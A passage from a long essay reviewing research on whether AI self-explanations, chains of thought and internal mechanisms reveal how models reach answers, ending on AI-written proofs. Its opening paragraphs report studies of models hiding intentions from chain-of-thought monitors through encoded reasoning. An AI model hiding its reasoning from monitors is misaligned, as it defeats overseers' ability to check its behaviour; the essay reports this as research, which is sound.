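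The written steps matter more when the model can't do the task without them. Most people can give 7 × 8 from memory and make up an explanation afterwards, but their working for 4,738 × 5,926 is usually how they got the answer. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied this idea by repeating earlier hint experiments with hints that were harder to use, so that a model had to reason through several steps to benefit from them. The models then wrote out this reasoning.

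A model needs to write out its use of a hint only when the hint itself is hard to use, even if the question is hard. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned simple hints less often on harder questions, presumably because following a simple hint takes no written work. Even when written steps are necessary, they may not mean what they seem to mean, since a model could write them in a kind of code. Emmons and colleagues found that models could learn to hide their intentions this way, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

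Most users can't check this themselves. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. In May 2026, OpenAI released the reasoning behind its solution to a famous mathematical problem as a summary that two experts had prepared with the help of another model.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

We can ask a model what would change its answer instead of asking for its reasons. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different for it to predict a low risk, and the model replies that a systolic blood pressure of 110 would be enough. Researchers call this reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

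Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, judge such explanations by two criteria. An explanation is valid if the model changes its prediction when it sees the altered case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would have worked. If the model would predict a low risk at 120 but not at 130, then an explanation that gives 110 is valid but not minimal, and one that gives 130 is invalid.

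Checking minimality requires knowing exactly where the model changes its mind. Mayne and colleagues therefore made three small datasets containing every possible combination of a few features, with between 1,600 and 1,936 cases in each, and asked each model for a prediction in every case. They could then calculate how far an explanation overshot:

overshoot = *d*(original, explanation) − *d*(original, nearest case with the other prediction),

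where *d* is the distance between two cases and 1 is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other. Suppose that blood pressure was the only feature and ranged from 80 to 180. In the doctor's example, 110 is 0.25 away from 135 and 120 is 0.15 away, so the overshoot is 0.10.

When asked only for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave valid ones, but the changes were much too large. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 responded 46 per cent of the time with the largest house in the dataset, which had four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This would change the prediction, but we learn almost nothing from it about which features mattered or by how much.

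When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income dataset, the share of valid explanations fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. The table shows the results for o3, and its overshoot figures include only valid explanations.

| o3 | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, any change | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Overshoot, smallest change requested | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
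| Found the smallest change, any change (%) | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Found the smallest change, smallest change requested (%) | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 |

People who explain a decision often pick a clear case over a borderline one, as a doctor might, so a large change isn't always a bad explanation. But the models also failed when told exactly how the researchers would measure the size of a change. Unstable predictions don't explain the failures either. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3, and 91.4 per cent of its invalid explanations stayed invalid in every version. In their chains of thought, the models didn't try to predict how they would answer the altered case, and telling them to do so hardly helped. Nobody gave people the same task, so we don't know whether people would do better.

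A model can also be wrong about both the subject and itself. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, gave a Llama model a word problem about a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, 2 more pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total, which makes 16 pounds. The model got this right. Asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. That gives 22, and the box would have to start with 3.5 pounds to reach 25, so the model had made a mistake in arithmetic. When it was given the new problem in a separate conversation, it answered 26, so it had also failed to predict its own answer.

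These tests have an advantage over experiments on people. We can start a language model again with a changed question, but we can't have a shopper make the same choice afresh with the stockings in a different order. When a model picks its words partly at random, some researchers think we must also keep the random draws the same, as we kept *U* fixed in the coin example. Beckers replies in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that these draws are best treated as pure chance, not as hidden facts about the model. On this view, the right test is to ask the changed question, several times if necessary.

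Results from 2026 are more encouraging for larger models, but the test was easier. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The test was easier because a model can often reverse its verdict on a review by changing "terrible" to "great", without knowing where its verdict would switch. Asking the models to identify their reasons before editing made the explanations more convincing, because the edits were more like the reasons people gave, but less faithful, because the edits were less likely to change the models' own answers.

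*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models for the three most important factors in a decision, then removed factors from the input to see which ones the decision depended on. The models' choices were partly right but did not reliably include the three strongest factors. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two language models had to support predictions about clinical trials with quotations from the trial plans, but 16 to 19 per cent of the quotations were not in the plans.

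### Predicting a system's other answers

If a self-explanation reports what an answer depends on, it should help us predict the system's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested it with 28 people, who saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. For instance, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

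The explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 700 questions. Some explanations helped because they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, while others were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe cases like this in which an explanation led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

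AI judges gained much more than people did from the same kinds of explanation. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger judge's by about 15. A study that uses only AI judges could therefore exaggerate how much explanations help people.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Chains of thought that the models wrote before answering improved its predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations they wrote after answering improved them by only 3 to 4 points.

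Chains of thought reveal less about how a model works than this result seems to show. Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's chains improved predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points and predictions about the other models by 18. So about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on whose reasoning it was, and only the remaining 6 points can be evidence about Llama 3 in particular. For example, one chain pointed out that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That is a fact about the passage, and it would help anyone predict how any careful reader would answer a question about an Office of Eastern Medicine.

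Another method changed the passage to find which sentence most affected an answer. Quoting that sentence improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, but when a language model rewrote the findings in smoother prose, the improvement was only about 2 points.

### Explanations that leave too much out

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the answer. Suppose a model flags a card payment as fraud because it was large and made far from the cardholder's home. If that is the whole reason, the model should also flag other large payments made far from home.

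But whether an explanation seems sufficient can depend on which other payments we try. The explanation for 153 given by the student who looks at the last digit seems sufficient if we test it only on 3, 33, 63 and 93, which all end in 3 and are divisible by 3. It fails once we include 13. Nguyen and colleagues prove that any explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another, unless every input that fits it gets the same answer.

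They therefore let the model choose the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues describe the test in these steps.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The same model sees only the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers those inputs in the usual way.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

In the fraud example, the model might invent ten payments that fit its explanation and then flag only six of them. The explanation would then be insufficient, judged by the model's own examples. Unlike a hint experiment, the test doesn't require researchers to guess in advance what might have swayed the model.

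The models' explanations generally failed, and those from larger or more accurate models were not much better. The explanations could still be true. Traffic can be the true reason someone was late, even though people sometimes arrive on time despite traffic. Most everyday explanations would fail a strict test of sufficiency because they leave out what the listener already knows. Still, someone who used the models' explanations to predict their behavior would often be wrong.

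### Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training does little to reward a language model for learning how it makes decisions, so researchers have tried adding training that does. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between products for invented characters, each of whom gave a different weight to features such as price. The training data included the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how much each feature counted, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people about homes.

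The weights were random, so a model could not guess them from general beliefs about what people want. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), two models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, while models without this training did no better than guessing. Extra training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new kinds of choice. It also improved reports about preferences the models had before the experiment.

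*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later work that trains models to report their reasoning, their goals, and changes that training has made to them. An advantage is that anyone can get these reports by asking a follow-up question in a chat.

But a model can give an accurate report without observing its decision. Training might have stored a separate fact, such as "price matters most to me", which the model retrieves when asked. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained a small model to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. It could then report what its first word would be, although nobody had trained it to answer that question. It seems to have done this simply by treating a question about its reply as if it were the original prompt.

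Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for a way to tell these possibilities apart. They require an introspective report to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that it comes from the process it describes. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Partway through training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nothing in the training had rewarded accurate reports. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately.

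A network processes text in a series of layers, and in the later version of the model the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this move made the preferences available to the parts of the network that produce descriptions. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model. Its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained every layer.

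They then made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character's choices. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Researchers can use this difference to distinguish the two groups without reading the reports.

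The evidence from the 32 pairs is weaker than their number might suggest because Atkinson and colleagues built all the accurate models on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version. The measure may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the two versions. The reasons in this experiment were also unusually simple. Each was a list of five numbers, which the researchers could check because they had chosen the numbers themselves. They would have no such list for checking a model's reasons for refusing a loan or accepting a proof.

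## What is inside a system that answers correctly

Suppose a machine has added thousands of pairs of numbers correctly. It may follow a general procedure for addition, or it may use many narrow tricks that happen to work for those pairs. Like the doctored version of Galileo's law, the tricks could give the right answer to every question in a finite test.

Besides asking a neural network further questions, researchers can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes. The field that tries to work out a network's procedure this way is called mechanistic interpretability.

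### Adding on a clock face

Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. This is modular addition, in which we add as usual, divide by the size of the clock and keep the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

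There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training question right but did badly on the others, much as Ada would. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

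Nanda and colleagues found that the network converts numbers into angles. A full turn is 113 steps, so the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π/113. Turning by 55 steps and then by another 71 ends at the same point as turning by 13, so the network doesn't have to calculate the remainder separately.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a circle. It adds two angles using formulas that many people learn at school:

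cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is 1 for the right answer and less for every other. But on a single circle the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, so a tiny error could give one of them the highest score. The network therefore does the same sum on several circles, with steps *k* times as large. In the network the researchers studied most closely, *k* was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from circle to circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

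### How the general method took over

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which circles mattered, they went back through the training and measured how well the network would have done with only those circles, or without them. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training questions, then formed the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers. Accuracy on new questions jumped only in the last phase, so test scores alone would not have shown most of the change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then the memorised answers had acted as noise that spoiled the general method's results.

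The network lost the memorised answers because training penalised large weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. One compact method needs less weight than thousands of stored answers. Without such a penalty, the network never switched from memorised answers to the compact method.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. Activity throughout the network rises and falls in regular waves as the input numbers increase, as angles on a circle would produce. The cosine formula with five values of *k* accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's made the network's errors smaller. The strongest evidence is that deleting the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. This experiment is an intervention in Woodward's sense,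 and it shows that the answers depend on the circles.

Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that earlier researchers found an alternative method, nicknamed "pizza", and networks that ran more than one method in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have found different mechanisms after changing only the training settings. So even when we know a network has a general method, we can't tell which one from its right answers.

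### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, and the result seems much less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models, including Llama 3, complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers swapped in activity from other problems to find which parts of the network affected the answer. The model they studied most closely could answer using only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of its middle and later layers.

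Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the inputs is within a certain range. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such rules.

Crude rules can combine to give an exact answer. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers that end in 8, the best candidates are 158, 168 and 178. A third rule that favours answers from 140 to 165 makes 158, the correct answer, the best candidate. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a general algorithm. They also found the heuristics early in training, with no later switch like the one in the small network.

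In a 2026 study of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues traced several kinds of addition to the same 28 neurons, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) report in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6 and adds 8 to get 14. Later layers turn 14 into February. The same neurons add hours, weekdays and plain numbers. They add using circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, although a circle of 12 would seem more natural for months. On the circle of 5, the answer 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but on the circle of 20 all four have different positions.

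The two findings may be less opposed than they seem, because whether we see a bag of tricks or a procedure can depend on how we group the parts. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 looks like a trick when we study it alone, but it could be one part of a circle that repeats every 10 steps.

What we find inside a network can also depend on the mathematics we use to examine it. Researchers had thought that networks multiply on a clock face by a messier method than the one they use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a neat method by using a form of analysis suited to multiplication. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is the same as 3<sup>2</sup>, and 6 is the same as 3<sup>3</sup>. Adding the exponents gives 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5 on this clock. This matches ordinary multiplication,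 since 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A network that looks disorderly may therefore contain a general method that nobody has recognised yet.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models. They take understanding something to mean grasping how things are connected, and each tier involves a different kind of connection.

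The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It appears when the bridge comes up in different languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures, and only that bridge produces its strongest activity. To check that the pattern affects the model's answers, they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

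The next kind of understanding is of the state of the world, which connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. Some facts change, and the best evidence that a network can keep track of them comes from Othello, a board game in which one move can flip many pieces. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. They left a quarter of the possible openings out of its training, and it still chose legal moves in games that began with them. A separate program could read the board from the network's internal activity, with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent per square. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the network chose moves that were legal on that board.

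Li and colleagues used a separate program to read the board from their network, whereas Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello network itself to draw the board, which it often did wrongly. Both results can hold because a network can have information about the board and use it to choose moves without being able to use it well in a new task. Beckmann and Queloz also note that such networks seem to rely less on the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler tricks are then good enough.

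The highest tier is principled understanding, in which one principle connects many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that adds on a clock face, because it replaced thousands of separate answers with one method that also gives answers missing from the network's training data. They admit that this understanding is fixed once training ends. Finding a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem, as the ARC puzzles require, is a different ability.

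### Many mechanisms at once

A system that reaches a higher tier still has the mechanisms of the lower ones. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each day a new panel reads the notes on the table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the jury reaches one verdict at the end. The panels stand for the network's layers, and the notes for the information each layer leaves for the next.

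When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one route inside the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while a shortcut goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2, an early language model, twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task on its own, and found several sets that had little in common.

The mechanisms can also work against each other. Other researchers found a mechanism that correctly distinguishes logically valid arguments from invalid ones, but mechanisms that respond to the subject matter can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions."

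This affects what we can conclude from a good explanation. If someone explains a rhyme scheme well, we expect them to be able to use it, because we assume both abilities come from the same grasp of rhyme. In a language model, one mechanism may produce the explanation and another the poem. This would explain why GPT-4o had trouble with the ABAB scheme, and why Claude described the schoolbook method for a sum it had done another way. Queloz and Beckmann object to calling GPT-4o's understanding a mere façade, since something in the model produced a correct definition and spotted the mistake.

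Nor does a wrong answer show that a good mechanism is missing. Queloz and Beckmann describe four other things that can go wrong.

- The mechanism may not become active. Some of Llama 3's arithmetic rules work only for numbers in a certain range.
- It may be active but work from the wrong information. A network trained on Manhattan taxi routes made impossible turns, and its designers concluded that it had no true map of the streets. Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activity. They traced the errors to a weak signal of where on the map the taxi was.
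- Other mechanisms may outweigh it. On a task about balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.
- The model may have too little room to compute before it must answer, which a longer chain of thought can fix.

### Sound mechanisms in control

Queloz and Beckmann think we need a concept of understanding to decide which outputs to trust, but it shouldn't assume that everything a model can do has a single source. They propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if sound mechanisms produce its output. A mechanism is sound if its parts and steps match what matters in the subject closely enough that it would give reliable answers if nothing interfered. It must also activate in the right cases, apply correctly to the case at hand, and control the model's final answer.

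Block's machine would fail this test because nothing in its list of conversations corresponds to the structure of their subject matter, though a bag of heuristics might pass. Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding that a model lacks understanding just because it uses a crude rule, since several crude rules can be reliable together.

Researchers described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen. When they asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The description had activated a representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, which then activated representations of its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia representation, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, a sign of another diagnosis whose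 representation was also active. This is good evidence that a sound mechanism produced the answer, but only for this one patient.

Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish how deep a model's understanding is from how reliably that understanding controls the output. A model with a few narrow rules that it always applies could have the same patchy test results as one with an excellent general method that other processes often override. The first needs to learn more about the subject, while the second may need only further training in when to use its method.

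### Fractured understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a lower standard, under which understanding comes in degrees. A system understands some property of a thing if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it and can use the model to make roughly correct predictions.

One of Freeborn's examples is a small network that learned the shape of a doughnut from numbers attached to points in space. The training data didn't label holes, but the surface the network learned has exactly one, and Freeborn counts this as some understanding of that property. This seems generous, because any sufficiently accurate copy of a doughnut has one hole, and a separate program had to extract the surface from the network and check.

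Freeborn's main claim is that neural networks usually have real but fractured understanding. They capture genuine patterns, but as a patchwork of local solutions whose terms don't match the natural ones for the subject. A plausible explanation is that a large network can fit its training data in many piecemeal ways, and training improves it by small steps, so it is likely to reach one of these before a general principle. Once its errors are small, there is little pressure on it to reorganise. For the clock network, the penalty for large weights provided that pressure, and the problem had a simple solution.

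Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. They point out that parallel mechanisms can make a model more robust, since one can take over when another fails. Both accounts allow that a patchwork of mechanisms can be robust or can break down. They differ more in focus. Freeborn's account focuses on how unified a system's knowledge is, while Queloz and Beckmann focus on whether whatever controls its answers is reliable, however many parts it has. Reliability seems more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but a system with one principle should handle unforeseen cases better.

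### How much a mechanism shows

Freeborn accepts that much of human understanding is piecemeal too, as when someone catches a ball without being able to describe its path. Queloz and Beckmann reply that people's abilities still go together well enough for us to infer one from another, partly because we use pen and paper and explain things to each other until our ideas fit together. They are only partly right, since many of Mazur's students could calculate currents but not say what happens when someone closes a switch. Models' understanding may well be more piecemeal than people's, but nobody has measured both in the same way.

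These findings may also not apply to the largest models, since most come from small or older ones. Queloz and Beckmann argue that if a small transformer can form a sound mechanism, a large one should be able to as well, and that larger networks, if anything, tend to generalise better. They accept that this doesn't show which mechanisms a large model uses. Researchers can still investigate one kind of task at a time without mapping the whole model.

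Venhoff and colleagues found that a model without reasoning training already had patterns of activity for steps such as planning, checking and backtracking. When a simple program chose which step came next, the model closed most of the gap with the reasoning model. If this holds more widely, reasoning training mainly helps a model use abilities it already has.

The hardest objection is that having a sound mechanism is not the same as grasping reasons. A pocket calculator has a sound mechanism for addition that always determines its answers, but few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the clock network found its method itself, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But that is only a difference in origin, and Ben wouldn't understand his rule any better if he had stumbled on it himself. A better answer for them is that their concept is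 meant to guide trust, and we are right to trust calculators with sums.

This makes their standard useful, but it leaves out much of what Cara can do. She could explain why only the remainder matters, and she could add on a clock of any size. The network can do neither; it only takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs a third, so nobody can use it to find out what would happen on a clock with 114 positions.

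## When right answers are enough

We trust pocket calculators because they give right answers, and anyone who doubts an answer can work it out on paper. People who judge AI systems by results alone think we should treat these systems the same way.

### The case for results

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. On this view, called reliabilism, you don't need to know how the process works. People could tell what was in front of them long before anyone understood the eye, and someone who reads a total off a calculator knows the total.

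Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he seems irrational to believe it. The objection is much weaker if Norman has a notebook recording a thousand correct hunches. Users of an AI system usually have something like this record for the system's answers.

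AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks and has an excellent record. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it relies on very complex statistical associations and that "we don't know what they are, but they seem to work." Biologists can check a prediction by measuring the protein in a laboratory. Similarly, hurricane forecasters use AI models that learn from past weather records instead of solving the equations for moving air, and they find out within days whether a forecast was right.

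Long before AI, doctors relied on treatments that worked even though they couldn't fully explain why. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and that they still use lithium this way. Relying on a plausible explanation can even do harm. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. A large trial then found that patients who took two of these drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

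OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck takes a similar view of language models. He told Quanta Magazine that his company wants to build models that solve important problems, and that discussing what models can do is more productive than playing it down because of how they do it.

### Proofs that nobody can explain

The AI-written proofs of 2026 are a harder test, because a computer can guarantee that a result is true even when nobody can explain why. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's models. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, this gap never grows much faster than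 the square root of the number we count up to. The square root of a million is 1,000.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step against the rules of logic. Alpöge did not release a paper in ordinary language. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said such a paper would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and that the true figure was 60,000. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

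A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The verification confirmed four things.

- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent programs accept the proof. Two of them come with proofs of their own that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

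The third check is necessary. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard adds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. A checker guarantees only the statement in the code, so someone has to understand that statement.

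Some mathematicians want little more than this guarantee. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. After years of work, the referees of his own 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales later led a project to check the proof by computer.

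In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought that mathematicians' main task was to advance human understanding of mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, and Thurston believed this was because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted the proof.

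Thurston also drew on his own experience with foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. As a young man he quickly proved a series of strong theorems about them, and other mathematicians then began to leave the subject. He thought they left because his write-ups were hard for outsiders to follow and gave people answers when they wanted understanding, not because there was nothing left to discover.

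Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had prompted Thurston's essay by criticising mathematicians who announce results without complete proofs. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they reply that Thurston describes the understanding a teacher might want to give students but neglects the need for a reliable written record. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that people who quote Thurston often forget that he was defending himself after Jaffe and Quinn used his work as an example. He had never fully published the proof of one of his greatest insights. The 1994 dispute was about understanding without a complete proof, but the Riemann proof is complete and nobody yet understands it.

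Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that people can check it themselves without having to trust anyone. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has checked, but he writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that doing so is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it himself.

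This standard for knowledge seems too strict. Mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and a proof checker is a better authority than most referees. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that researchers have retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but have never had to retract one that had it. We know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, even though we don't understand why, and calling the proof an empty triumph undervalues that knowledge.

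Lakatos's imaginary class learned why Euler's formula fails for a hollow cube by asking what each step of Cauchy's proof required. The Lean code records, more completely than any paper could, what each step of the Riemann proof requires. But nobody can yet pick out the few steps that matter from the code's 17 million lines, so nobody can say which ideas might solve another problem.

Mathematicians may still find out. Aaronson thinks they will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. They have already done this for another AI proof. In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used a Claude model to prove a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture implies, roughly, that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer looks at the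 data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026) admits in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hasn't understood the proof yet, but other experts have, and four researchers wrote an exposition of it within days of the announcement.

Other proofs are much harder to read. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the reaction of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI, which had to piece together basic claims from all over the text. She described the central construction as "some alien craziness" but thought that people could learn a lot from it. AI proofs therefore vary in how hard they are to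 read, and AI can help people understand them.

### Accurate and dangerous

A proof stays valid whatever we do with it, but a prediction may stop holding once we act on it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals hoped to treat low-risk patients at home. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the best neural network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 86 per cent of the time, and a simpler statistical model did so about 77 per cent of the time.

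Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than those without it.

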